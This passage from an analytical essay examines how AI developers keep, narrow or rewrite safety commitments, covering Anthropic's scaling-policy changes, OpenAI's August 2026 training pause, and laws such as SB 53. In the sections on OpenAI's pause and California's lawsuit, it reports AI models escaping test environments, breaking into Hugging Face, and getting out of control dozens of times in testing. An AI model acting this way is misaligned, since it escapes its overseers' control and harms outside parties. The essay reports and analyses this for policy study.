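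Anthropic's broadest reason was the collective action problem that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones take the lead. It also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate". Its other reasons came from two and a half years of trying to apply the policy.

Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold. Then its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such studies finish.

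This explains less than it appears to. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, so the ambiguity had not stopped it from keeping its pledge. But the ambiguity did mean that the thresholds failed to provide the clear evidence Anthropic wanted for persuading governments and other companies to act.

Anthropic also argued that a single developer might find the safeguards for future models impossible to implement. Its example was the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which calls that level "currently not possible". But because Anthropic had never specified ASL-4 or ASL-5, nobody can check whether they would have required that level. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's fourth level for the most capable models.

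Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the missing levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because that "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. The decision deserves some credit, because easy definitions would have removed the obligation without changing the pledge's wording, and outsiders would have found that much harder to detect than an announced rewrite.

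The company's last complaint was that fixed lists of controls are "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its risks, though it admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. A list of controls is a poor fit for an unfamiliar model, but an auditor can check whether a developer has followed it.

### "Binding ourselves to the mast"

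Critics of the change argue that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has said that Anthropic employees called the policy binding.

An Anthropic employee who defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded part of this. The employee expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so that he could not follow the Sirens. The employee wrote that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the policy bound Anthropic in this way. But Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

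The employee is right about the text, because its amendment procedure let the board change the policy. But most people don't read as far as the amendment procedure, and a company benefits when they think its promise is irrevocable, because that helps it recruit worried researchers and reassure lawmakers. Habryka's account is one person's report of what others said, and an employee's remark is not company policy. If the account is accurate, though, people inside the company also thought the promise was irrevocable, and it is hard to blame outsiders for thinking the same.

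*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sides narrowly with Anthropic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also sees value in the new roadmap and Risk Reports, but notes that both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

Their comparison assumes that Anthropic would have broken the pledge if it had left it in place. Anthropic might have, but its record so far suggested it would have kept the pledge, since it had put ASL-3 into effect and found the burden reasonable. The pledge could also have been worth having even if Anthropic might eventually have broken it, because Anthropic would have had to do so in public, over a particular model, and with its staff knowing.

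### Why not use the competitor clause?

Since October 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival passed or neared a threshold. This clause seems to address the collective action problem, but Anthropic did not mention it when announcing version 3.0. Anthropic's reasons for not relying on the clause can only be inferred.

The simplest explanation is that the clause did not apply, since by Anthropic's own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. To use the clause, Anthropic would also have had to show that a rival's model was at or near a threshold, and it was struggling to show this for its own models.

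The clause would not have helped a company in the lead either. If Anthropic had reached a threshold and been unable to build the required safeguards, it could not have invoked the clause while no rival was near the threshold, and it would have had to stop. Anthropic's argument that some safeguards might be impossible for any single company applies here too, and only an amendment could deal with this case.

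Amending was easier in other ways. Anthropic needed its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not have to prove anything about the outside world. One amendment also covered every future model, whereas the company might have had to justify the exception again for each one. The economic theory of escape clauses would predict this. But Anthropic published its reasons and attracted criticism that a narrow exception for one model might have avoided.

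A more charitable explanation also fits these facts. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". A company that expects to need an exception arguably treats the public better by announcing it early than by discovering the need just before a launch.

### The threshold arrived within nine months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and not every change weakened it. In late April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed the promised access to unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. Anthropic had noted in version 3.0 that employees who saw the full report could object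 if the public version left out too much, and the July change weakened that check.

Version 3.4 seems to have been the latest text in mid-November. When Zinner (2026) examined Anthropic's policy page for *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the most recent dated entry on the page was the August Risk Report.

Two of the amendments changed the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic defines mainly as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In early April the company clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. On 8 July it added that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

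Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after that amendment, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If Anthropic had still promised to pause at this threshold, whether it had to pause could have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

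On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, one of the most serious in its policy. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. By contrast, Anthropic had explained the withdrawal of its pause pledge in a long public post.

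The policy that Anthropic replaced in February had a similar threshold. It required safeguards beyond ASL-3 if the growth of AI systems accelerated dramatically. Because the November decision was based on future models, the old pledge would probably have applied to the next model, not to those already on sale. Anthropic could not have trained or deployed that model without the stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, it has a list of work to do, and in November it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

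Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay later that month. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

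In April, Anthropic had added a reminder to the policy that it could pause even when not required to. But the old pledge would have kept the model on hold until Anthropic met a written standard, if it had finished writing one, while the new delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. This is also a pledge to pause, but only a change in the company's beliefs would trigger it.

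### Anthropic's earlier amendments

Anthropic had loosened its policy several times before it withdrew the pledge. Its policy page has a dated notice for most versions (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company admitted that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few places. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. These breaches were small and the company reported them itself, but it responded partly by relaxing the rules it had broken. In the new version, it extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. It argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence.

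In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It recorded the change in the log at the back of the policy, where it called the old approach unnecessarily complex. The shorter notice on its website leaves out the removal and mentions only the replacement, a commitment to review all the thresholds whenever Anthropic moves to stricter safeguards.

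The most awkwardly timed amendment came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only one group of insiders from the threats it covered, "highly sophisticated" employees working under a state's influence. In what Anthropic called a "minor revision" to a footnote, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised.

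Anthropic justified narrowing the security requirements by arguing that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to result from someone finding a way around the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed its mind about the threat or found that it could not meet the wider standard in time. When Anthropic later cited ASL-3 as evidence that strict safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost, it did not mention that it had narrowed the security requirements just before they took effect.

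### Changes at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Other companies' changes ranged from deleting a flat ban to replacing a single verb.

| Change | Original wording | Notice and reasons | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use, January 2024 | "Military and warfare" on a list of prohibited uses | A notice about clearer rules, which did not mention the ban | OpenAI disclosed work with the Pentagon within a week |
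| Google's weapons pledge, February 2025 | A list of uses it "will not pursue", with a warning that the list "may evolve" | A public post about competition for AI leadership | A new US administration had taken office two weeks earlier |
| xAI's response to emergencies, August 2025 | "Would", in a document marked as a draft | New text, with no explanation of the edit | xAI had released Grok 4 six weeks earlier |
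| Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold, September 2025 | A tenfold reduction in the cost or resources an attack needs | A public post that called the new definitions sharper | Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off an early warning for this threshold |

OpenAI's ban was part of the rules for its customers, so it constrained the company mainly by limiting whom it could sell to. After the edit, OpenAI still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people. There was a fair case for the change, because the old wording also ruled out harmless work such as software to protect military networks. In August 2023, while the ban was in force, OpenAI agreed to support a cybersecurity contest run by a Pentagon research agency, so it may already have been interpreting the ban loosely. But in its notice OpenAI described the ban's removal as an improvement in readability, and the public learned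 of it because a news site, The Intercept, compared the two texts.

Google adopted its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The pledge ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, along with surveillance that violated international norms. The phrase "principal purpose" limited the pledge's scope, and Google said at the time that it would continue to work with the military in other areas. Google has since replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the accompanying post, two executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. Their argument resembles Anthropic's about careless competitors, but it concerns countries rather than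 companies, and they didn't explain why a democracy's lead should depend on Google building weapons.

xAI made the smallest edit. Its February draft said it "would" notify the police in an emergency, and the revised version said it "may". The softer wording broke no promise, because the February text was only a draft. xAI had said it would publish the revised version within three months, but it took six. It had also promised, as a signatory of the Seoul pledge, to explain changes of this kind, and it arguably broke that promise by not explaining this one.

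Google DeepMind's case is the hardest to judge. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This ties the threshold to the harm that matters, since an attack can become ten times cheaper without becoming catastrophic. The company also extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But only Google DeepMind can say what counts as "sufficient", while outsiders could at least try to measure the earlier threshold, a tenfold reduction in cost.

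### When do companies rewrite a promise?

Several of these changes came when the promise was about to constrain the company, or already had. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it withdrew the pause pledge, Anthropic wrote that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an important research threshold. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard days before it first had to meet it, and Google DeepMind replaced its number after a model had come close. Google's weapons pledge is a partial exception because it lasted almost seven years. Timing alone does not prove bad faith, because a company also learns most about a rule's defects when it first has to apply it.

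In these cases, firm wording led to revisions, which was not the effect its supporters wanted. Anthropic could not have trained a model without the required safeguards and still claimed to comply, so it had to change the text. A company that had promised to pause "where appropriate" would not have needed to withdraw anything. Firm promises are therefore probably overrepresented among known withdrawals, as they are among public disputes.

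The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that four companies had weakened their pause pledges. The institute campaigns for a pause, so it has a stake in the finding, but anyone can check it against the old and new texts. GovAI's researchers had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own pledges, but the finding does not show whether any did. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI were also endorsing a pause that all the leading developers would join, a shift away from pledges that each company could keep on its own.

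Anthropic was the most open of the companies that rewrote their commitments. It published its reasons, kept a log, and provided marked-up comparisons for several versions. But its policy page has no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, the most important change, and the log entry for that version consists of two sentences and a link to the announcement.

Anthropic also relaxed its rule on notice. Version 2.2 required it to publish changes before they took effect, whereas version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day. A company that wanted its promises to stay binding under pressure could instead delay any weakening for a fixed period after announcing it. With a 90-day waiting period, the wider security standard would still have applied when Claude Opus 4 was due to launch, and Anthropic would have had to meet it, postpone the launch, or publicly break its commitment.

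## When have AI companies kept a commitment at a cost to themselves?

AI companies have sometimes accepted delays, restrictions or lost business to keep a safety commitment, but broken promises attract more attention. Suppose companies keep 90 out of 100 promises, and reporters cover all 10 broken promises but only 9 of the kept ones. Readers might conclude that companies break about half of their promises.

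Companies also publicise their own sacrifices and can benefit from them, which creates a bias in the other direction. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says this nearly always makes those companies more interested in the practice. If a practice attracts staff, that benefit offsets part of the sacrifice. A kept commitment is therefore informative only if keeping it required a sacrifice and the company would not have done the same thing for convenience, legal compliance or publicity.

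### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had shown this for its earlier models, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon.

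The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that check questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. Such measures use computing power, inconvenience engineers and sometimes block harmless questions about biology. Anthropic later called the burden reasonable, so it was probably modest.

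Anthropic was not legally required to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because California's law on safety frameworks did not yet exist. It may have acted partly for publicity, since it presents itself as the careful developer. But on the same day it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older safeguards, which suggests that it was applying a test rather than just advertising. A lower rating for Opus 4 would also have been more convenient, and outsiders would have struggled to challenge a generous reading of the ambiguous evidence.

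Anthropic's record on security is less impressive. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before putting it into effect, so its protection against theft was weaker than it had originally promised.

### Refusing the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to give up two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

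Anthropic did not back down. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company (Voss, *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But the Pentagon had also designated the company a supply-chain risk under another law, and in September a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

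Of the commitments considered here, this one has the strongest evidence behind it. No law required Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the government punished it for refusing. Accepting them would presumably have prevented the designation. A public stand can win customers and recruits, but it was uncertain whether those gains would make up for the lost federal business.

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge at around the same time, so a general willingness to accept losses can't explain both decisions. One difference is that Anthropic could always keep the military limits by withholding its permission, whereas the pause pledge might have required safeguards that Anthropic doubted any company could build. Another is that the Pentagon was demanding the removal of the military limits, so Anthropic could hardly have loosened them as quietly as it once narrowed a footnote.

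### What the limits left open at Minab

The limits were narrower than they may first seem. They ruled out only "fully" autonomous weapons, so the military could still use Claude to sort intelligence and recommend targets if a person decided whether to attack. The surveillance limit did not protect foreigners, and because it covered only "mass" surveillance, it did not rule out watching selected Americans.

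The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how much this mattered. Maven, a military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

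Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that such a use would not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

His reading of the limit is natural, since an autonomous weapon normally means one that attacks without a human decision. But the limit set no standard for that decision, such as how long the person must spend on it or what evidence they must see. With a thousand targets in a day, a human would have been in charge of the final decision whether one officer worked around the clock with 86 seconds for each target, or fifty officers split the targets and had 72 minutes for each.

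Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role points to another weakness. Anthropic defended the limit despite considerable harm to itself, but it had little means of checking whether the military respected it. A company usually knows better than outsiders whether it is keeping its promises, but this limit governed a customer's conduct, and the customer held the records. If Anthropic cannot find out what its model contributed to a strike, it can hardly verify that a person made the decision.

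### What made OpenAI pause in August 2026?

Press accounts disagree about why OpenAI slowed its AI training in August 2026. Voss says the company paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, because Astra was rated Critical for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment.

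OpenAI gave both reasons, though on 7 August it had not yet rated Astra Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company could not rule out that level. The post adds that Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, which other OpenAI models carried out.

The pause was really several measures, and only some of them can be traced to the safety framework.

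| What OpenAI paused | Reason it gave | Link to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | None stated |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Possible Critical capability | Direct |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Both developments, along with rapid research progress | Partial |
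| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on 18 August | The same, and a need for more evidence of alignment | Partial |

The framework's instruction to halt development applies to models that reach the Critical level, but OpenAI also wrote that models "forecasted to reach" that level require additional safeguards during development. The safeguard requirement covered Astra before any formal rating and matches what OpenAI did on 7 August fairly well. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

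The timing of OpenAI's actions is some evidence that the framework affected its conduct. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of training and evaluations that used tools. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of that model with tools. In June 2025, it had similarly announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology, so its actions in August were not simply an improvised reaction to a scandal.

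The longer pauses are harder to attribute to the framework. OpenAI wrote that it needed to go beyond the framework's existing text, and a break-in by its own models would have given it reason to secure its research systems even without a framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks, during evaluations for which OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards. By then, California law also required OpenAI to follow its framework. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release.

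The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no figure. No formal agreement required its rivals to wait, so it could have lost ground during the pause. OpenAI also gave only a limited group of testers access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Even so, it launched the model 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

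### Anthropic's delays without a pledge

By November 2026 Anthropic had replaced its pause pledge with a policy that left most decisions about pausing to its own judgment, but it still held back some models. In his 30 November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

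Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages but treats the release pause as lasting six weeks. The pause had no stated end date. The six-week figure comes from a separate decision to move the initial training of the next model from November to January, which did not affect models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

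Anthropic delayed some launches and was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. The financial cost is less clear. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

Anthropic also had reasons to look cautious. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times has no choice.

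No published rule seems to have required Anthropic's release pause. Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral", and he justified the pause by saying the classifiers did not meet the standard the company believed more capable models needed. Outsiders cannot check whether the classifiers have reached that standard without knowing what it is.

These delays do not replace the old pledge. A pledge to pause matters most when a company wants to continue, and in November Anthropic already wanted to wait. If it wants to start training in January before its safeguards are ready, a pledge could hold it back when its present good intentions would not. A published rule would also let rivals and governments predict what Anthropic will do, which is hard to infer from one decision.

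Amodei hopes to "formalize these steps over time". A promise to continue an existing practice requires little change from a company at first, but it can constrain the company later if the practice becomes burdensome. So far Anthropic has been cautious about how much it promises. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic's trial period is 14 days.

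Some critics consider even the delays Anthropic has accepted far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

### Were the kept commitments more precise?

The commitments companies kept were not noticeably more precise than those that failed. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on terms such as "many" and "hardened", and Anthropic's military limits depend on "fully" and "mass". Two commitments that failed, xAI's limit on dishonesty and OpenAI's pledge of computing power, contained numbers.

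How a commitment treats doubtful cases may matter more than how exactly it defines its threshold. Anthropic protected Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted Astra, because neither company could rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI was also unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act autonomously for long periods, but it read its framework as requiring nothing until there was evidence that the model could. Even a vague threshold can constrain a company that must take precautions when in doubt, while an exact one does little if the company can treat an unclear result as a pass. These are only a handful of cases, though, and none required a company to give up a model permanently.

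A precise measure can also miss the conduct that matters. Pachocki's proposed limits rely partly on perplexity, a way of expressing a model's pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI paused in August. A ceiling on loss alone would not have required that pause. The measure would be better suited to checking Anthropic's January delay, which concerns initial training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December, and if the delay slows the company's progress, later points on that curve should show it.

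## Does legal enforcement give hedged wording more force, or invite more hedging?

Legal enforcement can give hedged wording more force or invite more hedging, depending on the clause. A state with subpoena power can find out whether outside testing was feasible, and a court can decide what "appropriate" means, but neither can do much to enforce a promise that a company "may" act. Laws that punish companies for breaking their own rules therefore give companies a reason to write "may". So far there is little evidence that companies have softened their frameworks in response.

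### A fine for breaking one's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. *Section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

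AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Even for the smallest of these companies, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and internal use of models, but the act sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company that promises to use outside assessors "where appropriate" has described its approach. If it then doesn't use them, the state could fine it for that only by showing that using them was appropriate.

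An earlier version of California's SB 53 was stricter. It would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had substantially followed their own protocol, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed both requirements. Amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

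The good-faith exemption covers only statements. If a company honestly misreads its own framework, the exemption gives it a defence for telling the public that it complied, but does not excuse the failure to comply. This could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI relied on its own reading of an ambiguous table.

SB 53 does little to slow down amendments. A company must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. The duty to justify changes is still useful. In 2025, xAI softened "would" to "may" without explaining why, and a similar unexplained edit could now lead to a fine if a court considered it material.

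SB 53's whistleblower protection may add more force to hedged clauses than its fine does. Some employees know whether, for example, an outside test really was infeasible. The act bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The public may still learn little, since these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish an anonymized annual summary of them.

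### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that standard whatever the company's own framework said. New York dropped the prohibition when it brought the act closer to California's law, so its act now also depends heavily on what companies write in their frameworks.

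Congress could still change how these laws work. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal bill, but it had not passed by mid-November.

The European Union relies less on companies' own wording. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show they have done so. A company that softens its framework must still meet the act's requirements.

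The Code's glossary also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something better. This definition leaves much open to dispute, but the company's own opinion is no longer enough. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

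### When a vague assurance misleads

Consumer law also applies to what companies say about safety, and it does not require them to have a framework. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its models escaped from tests. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. There is no publicly known fine under SB 53 yet.

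In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public that it implemented appropriate safeguards". That phrase is very vague, but the state interprets it using OpenAI's more specific claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

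If the court accepts this argument, a company could be liable for a vague assurance because of what the public reasonably took it to mean. OpenAI could answer that "appropriate safeguards" is too general for anybody to rely on, a defence lawyers call puffery. The claims about monitoring and secure test environments are harder to dismiss that way. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

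The case also shows that getting the facts can be hard even for a state. The Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The complaint says the company answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But during the investigation, OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing.

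Florida had already brought a consumer case in June, in which its Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the matter as still under deliberation.

### How a court measured "best efforts"

Courts have long dealt with promises to try. In 1972 Falstaff, an American brewer, bought the Ballantine beer brands and agreed to pay the seller 50 cents for every barrel it sold over the next six years. It also promised to use its "best efforts" to promote and maintain a high volume of sales. Falstaff was losing money. Under new management, it slashed Ballantine's advertising and closed distribution centres, and sales collapsed.

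In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1979), a federal appeals court held that Falstaff had broken its promise. Falstaff could consider its own interests and did not have to bankrupt itself selling Ballantine, but it could not pursue profit without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales. To estimate how much beer Falstaff should have sold, the trial court looked at sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two comparable brands.

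"Best efforts" was enforceable here because the contract stated what the efforts were for, and the court could compare Ballantine's sales with those of similar beers. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" usually has a purpose too, such as preventing severe harm. But a company can avoid causing a catastrophe for years by luck, so the absence of one is weak evidence that its safeguards are appropriate. Comparing its safeguards with those of rivals has the same weakness as a competitor clause. If Rheingold and Schaefer had been just as neglected, Ballantine's sales would have looked normal.

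The US Federal Trade Commission has faced a similar problem with data security, where it has spent years bringing cases against companies whose security it considered unreasonable. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let it pursue a hotel group that hackers had broken into three times. The court found that Wyndham had fair notice of what the law required, partly because of the commission's published guidance and earlier complaints. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not say what the laboratory had to do.

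A regulator could probably do something similar for AI. It would be easier to show that ignoring weeks of warnings was not "appropriate" than to write an order explaining what appropriate monitoring is. Precedents would add detail over time, but perhaps slowly, because only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, whereas Ballantine's seller had its own money at stake and could sue for it.

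California could also make the standard clearer without going to court. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design appropriate practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. In carrying out the act, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. If the state expected companies to explain in their frameworks how they decide what is appropriate, they could no longer meet the standard just by using the word.

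### The case for softening a promise

The law firm Davis Polk warns clients that SB 53 requires them to follow any practices they describe, "thereby creating an additional source of compliance risk". The obvious way to reduce that risk is to describe fewer practices or hedge them. A developer that changes "we will have outsiders test every new model" to "we may have outsiders test new models" leaves the state no testing commitment to enforce.

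The fine alone is a weak reason to hedge. If a company has a 10 percent chance of breaking the firm promise once in a year, its expected fine is at most $100,000, even if the state always finds out and wins. A delayed launch could easily cost far more. Its lawyers probably worry more about the lawsuit, the demands for internal documents and the publicity. The low maximum fine therefore limits the incentive to hedge as well as the incentive to comply. The $10 million fine in the earlier bill would have strengthened both.

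The timing of companies' revisions offers only weak support for the idea that SB 53 caused hedging:

- xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before SB 53 became law on 29 September. The bill had been pending since January, so the companies could have been preparing for it.
- Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, less than eight weeks after the act took effect. The timing fits, but legal exposure was not among the reasons it gave.
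- OpenAI kept its April 2025 framework, including the halt clause, for at least eight months after the act took effect.

One later change went in the other direction. Since July 2026, Anthropic has required itself to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. SB 53 has a similar rule for the documents it requires. Anthropic noted that its previous report already met the new standard, so the company probably had to change little.

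### Two documents for two audiences

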